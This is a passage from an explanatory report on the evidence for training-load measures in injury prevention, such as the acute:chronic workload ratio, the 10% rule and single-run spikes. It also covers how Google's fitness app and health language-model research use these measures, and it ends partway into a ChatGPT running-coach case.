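Balancing the data can also cause leakage. Injuries are rare, so a model can be accurate overall by predicting that nobody will get hurt. To prevent this, developers often create artificial injury records that blend several real ones. If they do this before separating the training and test sets, the test set will contain blends of injuries from the training set. Majumdar and colleagues say that developers should balance only the training data, since injuries should be as rare in the test set as they are in real life.

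A model's scores can be hard to interpret when injuries are rare. Piłka and colleagues trained their best model on 36 injuries and tested it on 371 records with 31 injuries. They report 90.0% accuracy, 92.0% precision (the share of injury predictions that were correct) and 97.6% recall (the share of injuries detected). These figures cannot all be true. Detecting 30 of the 31 injuries would give 96.8% recall, and detecting all of them would give 100%. A model with the reported precision and recall would also have been about 99% accurate.

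All the figures are consistent if the precision and recall describe the uninjured records instead. The model would then have correctly classified 332 of the 340 uninjured records but identified only two of the 31 injuries. A model that never predicted an injury would have been right 91.6% of the time. Another of the team's models, a set of rules with gradual rather than sharp cutoffs, has a reported recall of 23%, or about seven injuries.

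The study of 26 players compared its decision tree with a forecaster based on the ratio alone, and the tree did better. The tree also had data on speed, distance and previous injuries, so this result does not show that the ratio contributed anything to it. To find out, researchers would have to build the model with and without the ratio and test both versions on another club's players. Ding and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison, along with data on more injuries and an analysis plan written in advance.

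### Pain before the diagnosis

A coach can prevent injuries by controlling the ratio only if the ratio, or the change in training it measures, causes injury. One obstacle to showing this is reverse causation, in which an injury changes an athlete's training before anyone records the injury.

Suppose a runner who usually covers 40 km a week develops a sore shin, cuts back to 20 km for a week, and then sees a doctor, who finds a stress fracture. The coupled ratio for the week before the diagnosis is 0.57, so in a dataset this runner will seem to have been hurt after training too little. Another runner with the same sore shin covers 20 km a week for two weeks, feels better, and goes back to 40 km, which gives a ratio of 1.33. If the shin then gets worse, the injury will seem to have been caused by the spike in training, even though both runners were injured before their ratios changed.

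Researchers have tried to reduce this bias by ignoring the load in the last few days before an injury. Ding and colleagues found that some studies ignored three days and others seven. Neither period is long enough for the runner whose shin had hurt for two weeks. Ignoring those days also discards useful information, since a very hard session yesterday is an obvious possible cause of today's injury. Ding and colleagues suggest that researchers record early symptoms and ask why each athlete changed their training.

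### The match schedule

The match calendar can also produce an association between low ratios and injury. A team that eases off before every big match will often have a low ratio on match day, and players get injured far more often per hour in matches than in training. Verstappen and colleagues cite rates in elite youth soccer as high as 48.7 injuries per 1,000 hours of match play, compared with 2.0 to 19.4 across all activity. So low ratios will come before many injuries even if easing off does no harm.

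Luke Bornn and colleagues tested this idea by simulating 1,000 seasons based on data from Serie A and the National Football League. They made each player's risk depend only on what he did that day, so the ratio had no effect on injury. When they analysed the simulated seasons with common methods, injuries were 6.8% more frequent outside the sweet spot in the soccer data and 10.5% more frequent in the American football data. The association disappeared when they took the day of the training schedule into account. In summarising this result, *Training Load and Its Role in Injury Prevention, Part 2* suggests that the ratio predicts the upcoming training load.

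These effects are smaller than the pooled odds ratio of 1.9, so the schedule may not explain the whole association. But it could help explain why the ratio has the same association with contact and non-contact injuries, since both are more common in matches. The bias arises whenever some days are riskier than others and the ratio is unusually high or low on those days. This can happen even if a crowded calendar doesn't make players more prone to injury. *Training load and health problems in football* (2021), Dalen-Lorentsen's doctoral thesis, reports no difference in injuries between a season with congested fixtures and a regular one.

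### Stating a causal model

Researchers can adjust for the schedule, soreness or a previous injury, but the right adjustments depend on what causes what. If an old injury makes a player sore, and the soreness both changes the training and leads to a new injury, a study that ignores soreness will find a false effect of training. But if hard training causes the soreness, and the soreness leads to injury, adjusting for soreness will hide a real effect. The data could look the same in both cases, so researchers have to decide in advance which explanation is more likely and say why.

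*Training Load and Its Role in Injury Prevention, Part 2* argues that studies of the workload ratio have lacked a causal model, yet their recommendations are written as if they had shown cause and effect. It gives the example of ice cream sales and shark attacks, which are correlated even though selling less ice cream would not prevent attacks. Without a causal model, researchers can also leave out whatever is hard to measure. Satellite receivers do not work indoors, so studies that rely on them miss strength sessions in the gym. If a player swaps a run for a gym session, their recorded load falls, but their hamstrings may also get stronger. Researchers will then attribute any drop in injuries to the lower load.

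Wrong causal advice can do harm by making limits on training load too loose or too strict. The 2025 commentary *Training-load management ambiguities and weak logic* warns, as Gabbett does, that overcautious limits may leave athletes less prepared and so raise their risk of injury.

### The Norwegian youth football trial

A randomized trial avoids most of these problems, because chance decides who follows the ratio. Dalen-Lorentsen and colleagues ran the first one in Norway in 2018, with 482 elite players under 19 over a ten-month season. The trial's ISRCTN registration, *Training load management to reduce injuries in elite youth football*, states the hypothesis that managing each player's load can reduce injury risk. The researchers randomized whole teams so that teammates would not train under different rules, assigning 18 teams to use the ratio and 16 to plan their training as usual.

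In the ratio teams, players rated every session on their phones. Each Sunday the coaches entered their plans for the coming week into commercial software, which added each player's planned load to the load from the previous 21 days and calculated a coupled ratio. The software suggested more training if the ratio was below 0.8 and less if it was above 1.5, but a coach made the final decision.

Once a month, players in both groups reported any injury or illness from the previous seven days. The researchers called a problem substantial if it at least moderately reduced a player's training or performance.

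| Outcome | Ratio teams | Other teams | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any health problem | 65.7% | 63.8% | 1.01 (0.91–1.12) |
| Substantial health problem | 31.1% | 35.3% | 0.88 (0.72–1.06) |

The programme did not reduce health problems overall, and the confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than about 9%. The result for substantial problems is less clear, with an interval running from a 28% reduction to a 6% increase. The researchers had calculated that they needed 760 players to detect a 40% reduction, but they analysed 394.

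Nine teams withdrew soon after randomization. Seven of them were in the ratio group, and four of those seven wanted to be in the other group. The remaining players in the ratio group answered 62% of the health questionnaires, against 76% in the other group. Of the 11 coaches who finished the season with the software, eight said how often they had used it, and five of those eight said every week. That fraction seems to be the source of the 63% compliance reported in *Facilitators and barriers for implementation of a load management intervention in football*, a survey of the trial's players and coaches. Half of the ratio coaches in the survey spent more than 30 minutes a week on the programme.

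Nobody recorded how often the software raised an alert or how often a coach acted on one. The other teams did not record their training load, so it is also impossible to tell whether the programme changed how much anyone trained. The upper limit may rarely have mattered, because a player with the median weekly load of 1,470 units could have planned a week of about 2,650 without a warning.

Missing data could also have set off false warnings. The software counted a session that a player forgot to rate as zero. Players rated 15,253 of 25,004 planned sessions, or 61%, though the researchers give the response rate as 74%. If a player trained normally for three weeks but rated half of the sessions, a plan for one more normal week would have had a ratio of 1.6. The software would have advised the coach to cut the training, although the player's workload had not changed.

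These weaknesses make the trial a poor test of whether sudden increases in load cause injuries. It is a better test of whether giving coaches the ratio helps, because everyday coaching also involves forgetful players and busy coaches. However, the players also reported colds and other illnesses, which may have nothing to do with training and would dilute any effect on injuries.

Supporters of the ratio usually reply that nobody should apply one range to everyone. A review of the trial by Physio Network, which summarizes research for physiotherapists, says that the result does not make load management futile, because practitioners can consider previous injuries, strength and past responses to training. Hulin and Gabbett had made a similar point in their 2018 clarification. Dalen-Lorentsen and colleagues accept that their approach was one-size-fits-all, but point out that when they planned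 the trial, the published advice was to use similar thresholds for all players.

The reply is fair, but if the ratio works only when an experienced coach combines it with everything else they know about the player, the benefit may come from the coach rather than the ratio. A trial could test this by giving some coaches all the other information and others the same information plus the ratio. The reply does not apply to software that uses the 0.8 to 1.5 range for every user, because that software does much the same as the software in the Norwegian trial, usually without a coach to overrule it.

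## Weekly load or the single session

The ratio adds up a whole week of training, so one very long run counts the same as several short ones with the same total load. The 10% rule has the same limitation, because it compares each week's total distance with the previous week's. In 2025 a research team led from Aarhus University in Denmark proposed a different measure for runners, the single-session spike, which is a run longer than the longest one in the previous 30 days.

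### Three measures of the same month

Suppose a runner does four 10 km runs a week for two weeks, then catches a cold and does only two in the third week. The runner's longest run in the past 30 days is 10 km. The table compares three possible fourth weeks. The ratio is uncoupled, so the chronic load is the average of the first three weeks, 33.3 km.

| Fourth week | Distance | Workload ratio | Change from third week | Longest run against the previous longest |
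|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four 10 km runs | 40 km | 1.20 | +100% | No change |
| Six 10 km runs | 60 km | 1.80 | +200% | No change |
| One 5 km run and one 16 km run | 21 km | 0.63 | +5% | +60% |

The week of four 10 km runs breaks the 10% rule by a wide margin, although the runner is only returning to normal, and the ratio stays in the sweet spot. The week of six runs looks dangerous on both weekly measures but has no single-session spike. The last week satisfies the 10% rule, and its ratio is so low that software aiming for the sweet spot would suggest more running. However, its 16 km run is 60% longer than the next longest that month.

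Weekly measures also disagree with one another in real training logs. In *Comparison of Weekly Training Load and Acute:Chronic Workload Ratio Methods*, Cloosterman, de Vos and colleagues (2024) analysed 22,839 runs by 430 recreational runners in the Netherlands. They flagged runs where weekly distance had risen by at least 30%, or where the workload ratio was at least 1.5. The weekly change flagged 33% of runs, the uncoupled ratio 26%, the exponentially weighted ratio 19% and the coupled ratio 16%. Excluding the uncoupled ratio, at least one method flagged 9,886 runs, but all three flagged only 15.6% of these. Some of the disagreement comes from the thresholds, since a 30% rise is easier to reach than a ratio of 1.5. About 48% of the runs would have broken the stricter 10% rule.

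### The trial of the 10% rule

Buist and colleagues tested the 10% rule in *No effect of a graded training program* (2008), a randomized trial of 532 novices preparing for a four-mile (6.7 km) run. Everyone trained three times a week, mixing running with walking, and started with 10 minutes of running per session. One group followed a standard 8-week programme, and the other followed a graded 13-week programme that increased running time by 10% a week. An injury counted if it restricted running for at least a week. In the graded group, 20.8% were injured, compared with 20.3% in the standard group.

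With groups of this size, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points either way, so the rule could still have a moderate benefit. The graded group also had five more weeks in which to get hurt. If everyone had completed their programme, the weekly injury rate would have been about 1.8% in the graded group and 2.8% in the standard one. But a lower weekly rate doesn't help a beginner reach the start line uninjured if the programme lasts that much longer.

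The trial also provides indirect evidence about single sessions. If a runner's three weekly sessions are similar, a 10% limit on weekly running time also keeps each session from growing by much more than 10%. For beginners doing short runs, that did not reduce the number of injuries.

Observational studies of runners disagree about weekly increases. Cloosterman and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Rasmus Nielsen and others in which runners who increased their weekly distance by more than 30% seemed more vulnerable to injury than those who increased it by less than 10%. The results for the workload ratio conflict more sharply. Among runners training for the New York City Marathon, ratios of 1.5 or more were associated with more injuries. In a Dutch study of 435 recreational runners, higher ratios were associated with lower injury risk.

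### The Garmin cohort

*How much running is too much?* (Frandsen, Hulme, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) compared all three measures in the same runners. The study followed 5,205 adults for up to 18 months and analysed 588,071 runs recorded on Garmin watches. The runners' average age was 45.8, and 22% were women.

Physiotutors' *Running Injury Prevention* (2025), a review for physiotherapists, describes the method. Runners reported their injuries in a weekly questionnaire. Pain counted as an injury only if it had made them cut the distance, intensity or frequency of their running. The researchers linked each injury to the runner's most recent run if it was no more than ten days earlier, and stopped following runners after their first injury. They adjusted for age, sex, body mass index, running experience and earlier running problems.

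In all, 1,820 runners (35%) got injured. About 72% of these injuries were overuse injuries, the outcome that the researchers studied. They sorted every run into one of four bands, using the same cutoffs for each measure. A 12 km run by someone whose longest recent run was 8 km, for example, is a 50% increase and therefore a moderate spike. The results for single sessions were:

| Run compared with the longest in the past 30 days | Hazard ratio for overuse injury | 95% interval |
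|---|---|---|
| Shorter, or up to 10% longer | 1 (reference) | |
| Over 10% to 30% longer (small spike) | 1.64 | 1.31–2.05 |
| Over 30% to 100% longer (moderate spike) | 1.52 | 1.16–2.00 |
| More than 100% longer (large spike) | 2.28 | 1.50–3.48 |

The change in distance from one week to the next was not related to injury. The ratio had a negative dose-response relationship with injury, meaning that runners with higher ratios got injured less often.

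Two of the researchers described the ratio result differently in *How much running is too much?*, a post on the blog of the *British Journal of Sports Medicine*, which had published the study. They reported "no clear association" for the ratio. If there is no association, the ratio is merely useless to runners. A negative association, taken literally, means that runners can protect themselves by suddenly running much more each week, which nobody recommends. Such an implausible result suggests that something in the data or the analysis is distorting the weekly comparison, and the same distortion could affect the comparison of single sessions.

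Even a large spike, in which runners more than doubled their longest recent run, rarely led to an injury. Runners had about 1,310 overuse injuries in 588,071 runs, or about one in every 450. If that is roughly the risk of an ordinary run, the risk is about one in 275 for a small spike and one in 200 for a large one. An alarm that sounded only for large spikes would still be false about 199 times in 200.

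### Sudden increases or simply long runs

The hazard ratios fall slightly from small to moderate spikes and then rise for large ones. A single hazard ratio of 1.7 for every spike would lie inside all three intervals, so the study does not establish that larger spikes are more dangerous. Physiotutors suggests that hills, running surface, footwear and other factors the researchers did not measure may have blurred the pattern. Pace may have blurred it too. *How Much Running Is Too Much?*, a critique on the blog Running with Rock, points out that experienced runners may slow down when they add a lot of distance, while novices may not.

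A more basic difficulty is that every single-session spike is a long run for that runner. The researchers calculated injury rates per run, and a longer run has more steps in which an injury can occur. Suppose a runner usually covers 8 km, and the longest run in the past month was 12 km. A 14 km run is only a small spike, but it is 75% longer than usual. If each kilometre carried the same risk, that run would be 1.75 times as risky as the usual one, even if sudden increases had no effect of their own. That is close to the hazard ratio of 1.64 for small spikes.

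One result counts against this explanation. Running with Rock quotes the paper's figure of a 19% higher injury rate for runs that were 1% to 10% longer than the previous longest. These runs are also much longer than usual, so if distance alone were responsible, their injury rate should have been nearly as high as for small spikes. But the 19% increase was not statistically significant, and the true figure could be considerably higher or lower. A better test would compare runs of equal length, such as 14 km runs by people whose longest recent run was 12 km and by people who had recently run 14 km.

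Another objection in the critique is that the study links each injury to the most recent run. A runner whose longest run in the past month was 12 miles might run 14 on Sunday, feel fine, and notice a sore knee after a short run on Tuesday. The injury would then be linked to Tuesday's run. This error would usually hide the effect of a spike, so the true hazard ratios may be higher than the published ones. According to Physiotutors, most runners reported their injury on the day of a run or within two days of it, and the link between spikes and injury held up when the researchers tried other injury definitions and cutoffs.

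Physiotutors also objects that comparing one session with the next may mean little for runners who alternate long, easy runs with short, fast ones. This objection is mistaken, because a 5 km interval session between two long runs does not change the longest run of the past 30 days. The 30-day limit is a more serious weakness, because a marathon runner returning after five quiet weeks can have the same spike as a beginner trying a new distance, even though the marathon runner may have run that far dozens of times.

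### How a high ratio could look protective

Running with Rock gives an example from the blogger's training log. After weeks of 70, 60, 75, 55 and 42 miles, the last two shortened by a holiday, the blogger planned to run 75 miles. Dividing 75 by the previous three weeks' average of 57.3 gives a ratio of 1.31, a moderate spike in the study's terms, but 75 miles was a normal week for this runner. If most high ratios come from people returning to a distance they are used to, high ratios will look safe. Someone who increases distance by 8% every week for months keeps a ratio near 1.17, which is not high, yet may be taking a greater risk.

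Reverse causation could also produce a negative relationship, because runners counted as injured only if pain had made them cut back on running, which lowers the ratio. The study's reference band included every ratio up to 1.1, so it would contain most of these cases and make the other bands look safer. Because the band was so broad, the study also did not test whether injuries are least common between 0.8 and 1.3.

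Counting injuries per run can have a similar effect. A runner with an old tendon problem might have a 1% chance of a flare-up in any week, however much they run. That is 0.33% per run in a week with three runs and 0.2% per run in a week with five. If all the runs are the same length and the previous weeks had three each, the five-run week has a ratio of 1.67. It will seem 40% safer, although the runner's chance of injury that week is the same.

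In the same Garmin project, high-mileage runners were safer per kilometre but probably not per week. In *Using Self‐Reported Training Characteristics to Better Understand Who Is More Likely*, Abrahamson, Lindman and colleagues (2024) counted injuries over each runner's first 1,000 km. Of the runners whose longest recent week was under 15 km, 69% got injured, compared with 38% of those who had run more than 105 km in a week. But 1,000 km takes about 67 weeks at 15 km a week and less than ten weeks at 105 km. If the runners had kept to those distances, the injury rate would have been about 5% a week in the high-mileage group and about 1.8% in the low-mileage group.

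These explanations are plausible, but outsiders cannot check them against the data, because the runners' consent form does not allow Aarhus University to share it.

### Ultramarathon and marathon runners

A smaller study of much longer distances also found little support for the ratio. *Assessing the relationship between training load and injury in ultramarathon runners* (Burgess, Durand and Buchholtz, 2025) used watch data and injury histories from 106 finishers of the 2018 Comrades ultramarathon, a race of about 90 km in South Africa. The data covered the 12 weeks before the race and the two weeks after it, and 40% of the runners had at least one injury. The ratio had a shallow U-shaped relationship with injury that was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). Runners who covered less distance had more injuries (p = 0.02).

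Burgess and colleagues suggest that low training loads left runners unprepared for the race, but their data also fit the opposite explanation, that injured runners trained less. The estimated risk was highest in weeks with no running, at 2.3 times the risk for someone running 107 km a week. Runners can't get a running injury in a week when they don't run, so many of them must have been hurt already. The runners also reported their injuries from memory, up to five months after the race, and the study did not include anyone too badly hurt to finish.

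The race was a single-session spike for almost everyone. The runners averaged 54 km a week and then ran about 90 km in a day. Injuries were most common in the week after the race, when 13.2% of the runners had one, compared with about 5% in an average week. This fits the idea that one very long run can injure people, but the race was also hilly and competitive, and its last 30 km were mostly downhill.

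Prediction models for marathon runners do not clearly favour either measure. *Predicting self‐reported injury status among runners* describes models built on weekly reports from people training for the New York City Marathon. One had a c-statistic of 0.87, but its two best predictors were pain and injury in the previous week, so it largely identified runners who were already hurt. A second model, tested on data with fewer injuries, had a c-statistic of 0.67. Its best predictor was the previous week's pain, followed by the coupled ratio from two weeks earlier, while the longest distance run in a day ranked fifth.

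### Better supported or only newer

For recreational runners, the single-session spike has better evidence behind it than the ratio. The Garmin cohort study measured both in the same runners, who had over 1,300 overuse injuries, and only the spike was associated with more injuries. The best-known evidence for the ratio comes from much smaller studies of team sports. But the evidence for the spike comes mainly from one exploratory, observational study, and no trial has tested whether limiting the longest run prevents injuries. The 10% rule and the ratio also seemed sensible before trials of each failed to find a clear benefit.

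The hazard ratios do not support the claims in Aarhus University's press release, *Everything we thought about running injury development was wrong, study shows*, that running injuries most often happen in a single session and that risk rises exponentially with distance. Even if every spike carried the highest hazard ratio, 2.28, spikes would have to make up about 30% of all runs to account for half of the overuse injuries. Someone who runs three times a week would have to beat their longest recent run by more than 10% almost every week, and thirteen successive increases of that size would turn a 10 km run into one of more than 34 km. Most of the injuries in the cohort therefore almost certainly followed ordinary runs.

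The researchers and their institutions also disagree about what the study means for the 10% rule. In the Luxembourg Institute of Health's *New Research Challenges Decades of Assumptions About Running Injuries* (2025), co-author Laurent Malisoux called the rule "a good guideline to follow", but the rule limits weekly distance, and the study found no relationship between weekly changes and injury. The study's own 10% figure was a cutoff the researchers chose for their reference band. In the BJSM post, Malisoux's colleagues wrote that the safe increase in a runner's longest run may be far less than 10%, and that other studies need to confirm their findings.

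Nielsen hopes that watches will use the new measure to show runners a green, yellow or red light during a run, and his team plans to make its algorithm free. A fixed 10% limit would be impractical for marathon runners. Someone whose longest run in the past month was 32 km would get a warning at about 35 km of the marathon. To avoid it, they would need a training run of more than 38 km in the month before the race. Nobody yet knows whether that longer run would prevent more injuries than it caused.

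## How the ratio enters automated coaches

Consumer software often sends its advice straight to the athlete, with no coach to overrule it as there was in the Norwegian trial. Developers use the ratio in this software to set weekly targets. Researchers have used it as an input to language models, as the answer key for scoring them and as the subject of a test question. Limits on weekly load can also act as guardrails, which are fixed rules that block or change what a language model proposes. Google has published the most detail, because it sells watches, runs an AI coach and releases research papers about both.

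### Google's weekly target

Google's help page *What are cardio load and target load?* describes two metrics in the Google Health app, formerly called Fitbit. Cardio load is a version of training impulse (TRIMP). It starts at zero each day and rises whenever the user's heart rate reaches the light zone or above, whether they are running or walking briskly. Target load is a suggested range for the week's total. Google lists two factors in its calculation, the user's goal (to maintain or improve fitness) and the acute:chronic workload ratio, which compares the last week of cardio load with the last month.

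Google tells users to think of the target as "a sweet spot for exercise", the same term Gabbett used for ratios from 0.8 to 1.3. It says staying within the range can help prevent overtraining, "reducing the risk of injuries and burnout". *Train Smarter, Not Harder* (Speed and Harle, 2024), a paper by two Google researchers, also presents the ratio as a way to set a target that helps prevent injuries. The help page gives no numerical limits for the range and does not specify whether the ratio is coupled, so users cannot tell how large an increase the target allows.

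It also gives several accounts of how the target is set. The first target appears after seven consecutive days and nights of wearing the device. After two weeks, the app bases a personalized target on the average of those weeks. For users without a paid subscription, the weekly target depends on the average of the previous four weeks. The first target rests on a single week of data, so the ratio cannot contribute to it.

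If the target is the average load of the previous four weeks, a user who meets it exactly has an uncoupled ratio of 1.0 every week. Such a target goes up whenever the user does more, whether or not they are any fitter, though Google explains that the range goes up as the user's body gets fitter. A user who beat the target by 10% every week would see it climb by about 4% a week, and one who spent two weeks in bed would see it drop.

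Paying users can opt in to the Google Health Coach, an AI coach that sets and adjusts the target. Each week it chooses one of three settings: recovery, maintain or build. Patel and Thng (2025) explain in *How we are building the personal health coach* that the coach runs on Google's Gemini language models. One part of the system talks with the user, another analyses the data, and a third acts as a specialist, such as a fitness expert who writes plans. Google does not disclose whether the coach uses the ratio when it sets a target. The app still compares the last seven days with the last four weeks to give users a training status, such as "over training", so the coach may well have access to the same comparison, though this is an inference.

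Google used to set a daily target but now sets a weekly one, so that users can plan around rest days and busy days. It tells users who are busy or sick that they can make up the load later in the week. Suppose a user with a weekly target of 240 points usually earns 40 a day from Monday to Saturday but is ill from Monday to Wednesday. To reach the target, they need to average 60 a day from Thursday to Sunday, just after being ill. They could also earn most of the missing points in one very long run, the kind of session that the Garmin cohort study linked to overuse injuries. In both cases the week's total is the same as usual, so the ratio is too, and it would not show the problem. Elsewhere on the page, Google does advise users to listen to their bodies and rest when they need to.

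### What the Cardio Load study measured

In *Cardio Load in exercise and everyday life*, Google researchers Phillips, Cho and Harle (2026) analysed 31.2 million hours of data collected over six weeks from 40,000 Pixel Watch users in the United States, aged 18 to 80. That is about 18.5 hours of wear per person per day. Women averaged 221 points of cardio load a week and men 259, but users varied widely, with standard deviations of 156 and 169.

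Median weekly load barely changed with age. Between ages 30 and 75, the medians of the five-year age groups had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of less than 4.5%. The researchers conclude that the measure rewards people of different ages equitably. This matters for a consumer product, since a 70-year-old should be able to earn points as easily as a 35-year-old. But the finding doesn't show that the same load, or the same ratio, carries the same risk for both.

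Workouts accounted for 41% of cardio load for the typical woman in the study and 49% for the typical man, and everyday activity accounted for the rest. A week spent moving house can therefore raise the ratio, just as a week of extra running can. A cyclist who switches to running at the same heart rate for the same time keeps the same TRIMP score, but their shins absorb thousands of extra impacts.

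Phillips and colleagues also compared weekly and daily targets. Over the six weeks, the weekly target had a coefficient of variation of 23.6%, against 35.2% for the daily one. For a user whose weekly target averages 240, 23.6% is a standard deviation of about 57 points. Phillips and colleagues conclude that weekly targets are more consistent and so more practical for planning. This is a sensible reason to prefer a weekly target, but a steady target can still be wrong, since Google could bring the variation to zero by giving every user a target of 240 every week.

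The paper's abstract reports no injuries, fitness tests or race results, so the study provides no evidence for the help page's claim that staying within the range reduces the risk of injury. Although the study has about eight times as many participants as the Garmin cohort study, only the Garmin study is known to have recorded injuries.

### The ratio as an input to a language model

Patel and Thng say that the consumer coach needs numerical skills similar to those of the Personal Health Large Language Model (PH-LLM). Google's researchers made PH-LLM by further training Gemini Ultra 1.0, one of their general models, on examples of sleep and fitness coaching. The preprint *Towards a Personal Health Large Language Model* (Cosentino, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2024) describes the work. *Nature Medicine* published a later version, *A personal health large language model for sleep and fitness coaching*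 (Belyaeva, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers built 857 case studies from the data of consenting users, 507 on sleep and 350 on fitness. Each fitness case covered 30 days and included daily TRIMP, minutes in each heart-rate zone, sleep, resting heart rate, recent workouts, acute load, chronic load and their ratio. A language model generated the user's comments on how ready and sore they felt. From the case data, PH-LLM had to assess the user's training load, sleep and health, score their readiness to work out that day from 1 to 5, and make recommendations.

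In the prompt for the training-load section, the researchers told the model that values above 1.5 may mean a higher risk of injury, and that values below 0.7 may mean a risk of detraining, the loss of fitness from training less. The upper limit is the start of Gabbett's danger zone, and the lower one is slightly below his sweet spot. In the same prompt, they also told it to avoid generic advice and to base every insight on the user's own data, although a threshold of 1.5 for everyone is generic advice.

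Seven experts with advanced degrees related to athletic training worked on the cases. Gemini models drafted answers for 300 of them, and the experts corrected the drafts. The researchers used these corrected answers to train, tune and test PH-LLM. The experts wrote the answers for the other 50 cases from scratch. The researchers had based their prompts on the guidelines they gave the experts, so the experts may have read the same account of the ratio as the model.

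Experts then graded three answers to each of the 50 cases: one from a human expert, one from PH-LLM and one from the original Gemini model. No expert graded a case for which they had written the human answer. They scored each section from 1 to 5 on 15 questions, such as whether it used the right expert knowledge, referred correctly to the user's data or could cause harm. A grader who accepted the thresholds would count linking a ratio of 1.6 to injury as good use of expert knowledge.

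Overall, the human experts' grades for answers about fitness did not differ significantly from those of PH-LLM (p = 0.48) or the original Gemini model (p = 0.57). The experts scored significantly higher than PH-LLM only on the training load section (p = 0.005), which dealt with the ratio. The researchers also describe PH-LLM as weaker than the original Gemini model on that section, so the extra training apparently made it worse there. They suggest that some of the training examples contained errors, especially about rest periods.

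These p-values are less reliable than they look. The fitness comparison had more than 3,300 grades from only 50 cases, but the researchers' test treats each grade as independent. Lolli and colleagues found the same pseudoreplication in the basketball and weightlifting study. Most grades were near the top of the scale, which makes differences hard to detect. Graders who saw all three answers to a case side by side might also have recognized the human one by its style.

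In interviews afterwards, some of the experts commented on the model's mistakes. The researchers report that it was more sensitive to overtraining. One expert said that it "did a worse job of calling out detraining". In a few cases it missed a rise in resting heart rate that suggested the user was losing fitness.

The interviews do not establish that the ratio caused these misses, but it is a poor detector of detraining. Suppose an athlete with a steady load of 100 a week cuts it to 50 and keeps it there. The coupled ratio is 0.57 in the first week, 0.67 in the second, 0.80 in the third and 1.00 in the fourth. By then, a model that relied on the ratio would not detect the drop, although the athlete has been doing half of their normal training for a month. One expert made a related complaint that 6 or 12 months of data would have given more context than 30 days.

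PH-LLM also scored 88% on 99 multiple-choice questions from a practice exam for strength and conditioning coaches, while five professional trainers averaged 71%. The exam tests textbook knowledge, and a model could do well while relying on a poor measure of injury risk.

The researchers state that the main goal of such a model is to improve long-term health by changing behaviour, and that they evaluated neither health nor behaviour change. No user followed PH-LLM's advice in the study, so the results cannot show whether the advice prevents injuries or improves fitness. Google has long since replaced Gemini Ultra 1.0, so the grades are not a guide to what current models can do.

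The evidence for its newer research system has the same gap. Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, describe three cooperating agents built on Gemini 2 models. Health experts and users spent 1,350 hours evaluating the agents. The researchers say their results are evidence of good conversations and short-term task performance, but not of lasting changes in behaviour or better long-term health.

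### The ratio as an answer key

A second team at Google (Daswani, Bellaiche and colleagues, 2024) reused the 350 fitness cases in *Plots Unlock Time-Series Understanding in Multimodal Models* to test whether language models that accept images understand a series of measurements better as a chart or as a table of numbers. Most of the paper's tasks had nothing to do with athletic training. For the one called "readiness", the team showed a model a user's daily TRIMP scores and asked whether the load was trending up or down.

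They calculated the ratio for each case to get what they call "ground truth" labels. A ratio above 1.0 meant the load was trending up, and one below 1.0 meant it was trending down. They note that readiness depends on health, sleep, training load and how the person feels, but they chose training load because they could evaluate it quantitatively.

This is a reasonable test of reading charts, because the question is whether the last week was heavier than the month's average, which the ratio measures by definition. It does not matter whether the ratio is coupled, since the two versions are equal at 1.0. But in their introduction, Daswani and colleagues describe the two categories as "undertraining or overtraining", which are judgements about the athlete's health that the ratio cannot support. The table applies the rule to four invented athletes.

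| Athlete | Weekly load over four weeks | Coupled ratio | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady runner who adds one short jog | 200, 200, 200, 210 | 1.04 | Up (overtraining) |
| Marathon runner tapering before a race | 240, 240, 180, 120 | 0.62 | Down (undertraining) |
| Cyclist returning gently after flu | 200, 0, 0, 100 | 1.33 | Up (overtraining) |
| Swimmer whose usual load is 200 | 100, 100, 100, 105 | 1.04 | Up (overtraining) |

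The steady runner's ratio is well inside the sweet spot, so even Gabbett would not say the runner is overtraining. The swimmer has been doing half their usual training for a month. The rule also has no category for an athlete who is training about the right amount.

The charts made little difference. Compared with the table of numbers, they raised the F1 score of the larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, by 0.07 and lowered that of the smaller one, Gemini 1.5 Flash, by 0.08. F1 combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. A higher score would have meant that a model was better at estimating by eye a ratio that a watch can calculate exactly. A developer who took "readiness" to be a real ability might use this score to choose a model for a coaching product.

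### The ratio as a test question

Researchers at Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey included the ratio in a question. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *SePA*, describe a language-model coach that predicts a student-athlete's stress, soreness and injury risk from wearable data and then searches trusted websites for advice. To test whether the search helped, they had GPT-4o answer ten questions with and without it. Four experts, who did not know which answer was which, picked the better answer to each question. They were a psychology professor with expertise in wellness coaching, the head coaches of the field hockey and soccer teams, and the head strength and conditioning coach at the same institution.

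The first question was how to balance the ratio "to minimize injury risk". It assumes that athletes can lower their injury risk by controlling the ratio, which the Norwegian trial could not show. A good answer would question that assumption, but the experts had only two answers to choose from, and possibly neither did.

All four experts preferred the same answer, which gives a Kendall's W of 1.00. Kendall's W measures agreement from 0 to 1, and four people choosing between two answers can score only 1.00 (unanimous), 0.25 (three to one) or 0 (a tie). Four experts choosing by coin toss would all agree on a given question one time in eight. Experts can also agree on a wrong answer, since four coaches who had all learned about the sweet spot could prefer an answer that recommends it.

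The published totals do not show which answer about the ratio the experts preferred. The experts were unanimous on four questions, split three to one on four, and tied on two. The version with web search would have received 32 of the 40 votes if it had won every question that was not tied, but it received 26. It must have lost either one unanimous question and one three-to-one question, or three of the three-to-one questions. So the experts may have unanimously preferred the answer about the ratio that did not use the search.

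Ozolcer and Bae limited the search to 35 trusted domains, including those of professional societies, major medical centres and the research database PubMed. This should keep out a lot of bad advice, but a search of respectable sources could easily return the International Olympic Committee's 2016 advice on the ratio and miss the later criticism.

The system's own "injury risk" is also a proxy. The researchers trained it on data from 28 student-athletes, who rated their risk of injury from 1 to 7 three times a day. It therefore predicts how athletes will rate their own risk, and the study does not compare those ratings with actual injuries. For athletes the model had not seen before, its predictions were less accurate than guessing the average rating every time. Another of the ten questions asked for a leg workout based on the user's "current injury risk level".

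### Load caps as guardrails

A language model can state a sensible rule and break it in the same reply. *Exploring Large Language Model as an Interactive Sports Coach* (Lee, 2025) records in detail how Lee, a 25-year-old researcher at Yonsei University in South Korea, used ChatGPT for nine weeks to prepare for a half marathon. When he asked whether he was running too little, ChatGPT replied that he should increase his weekly distance gradually, by 5–10%, and that 20–25 km a week was appropriate.

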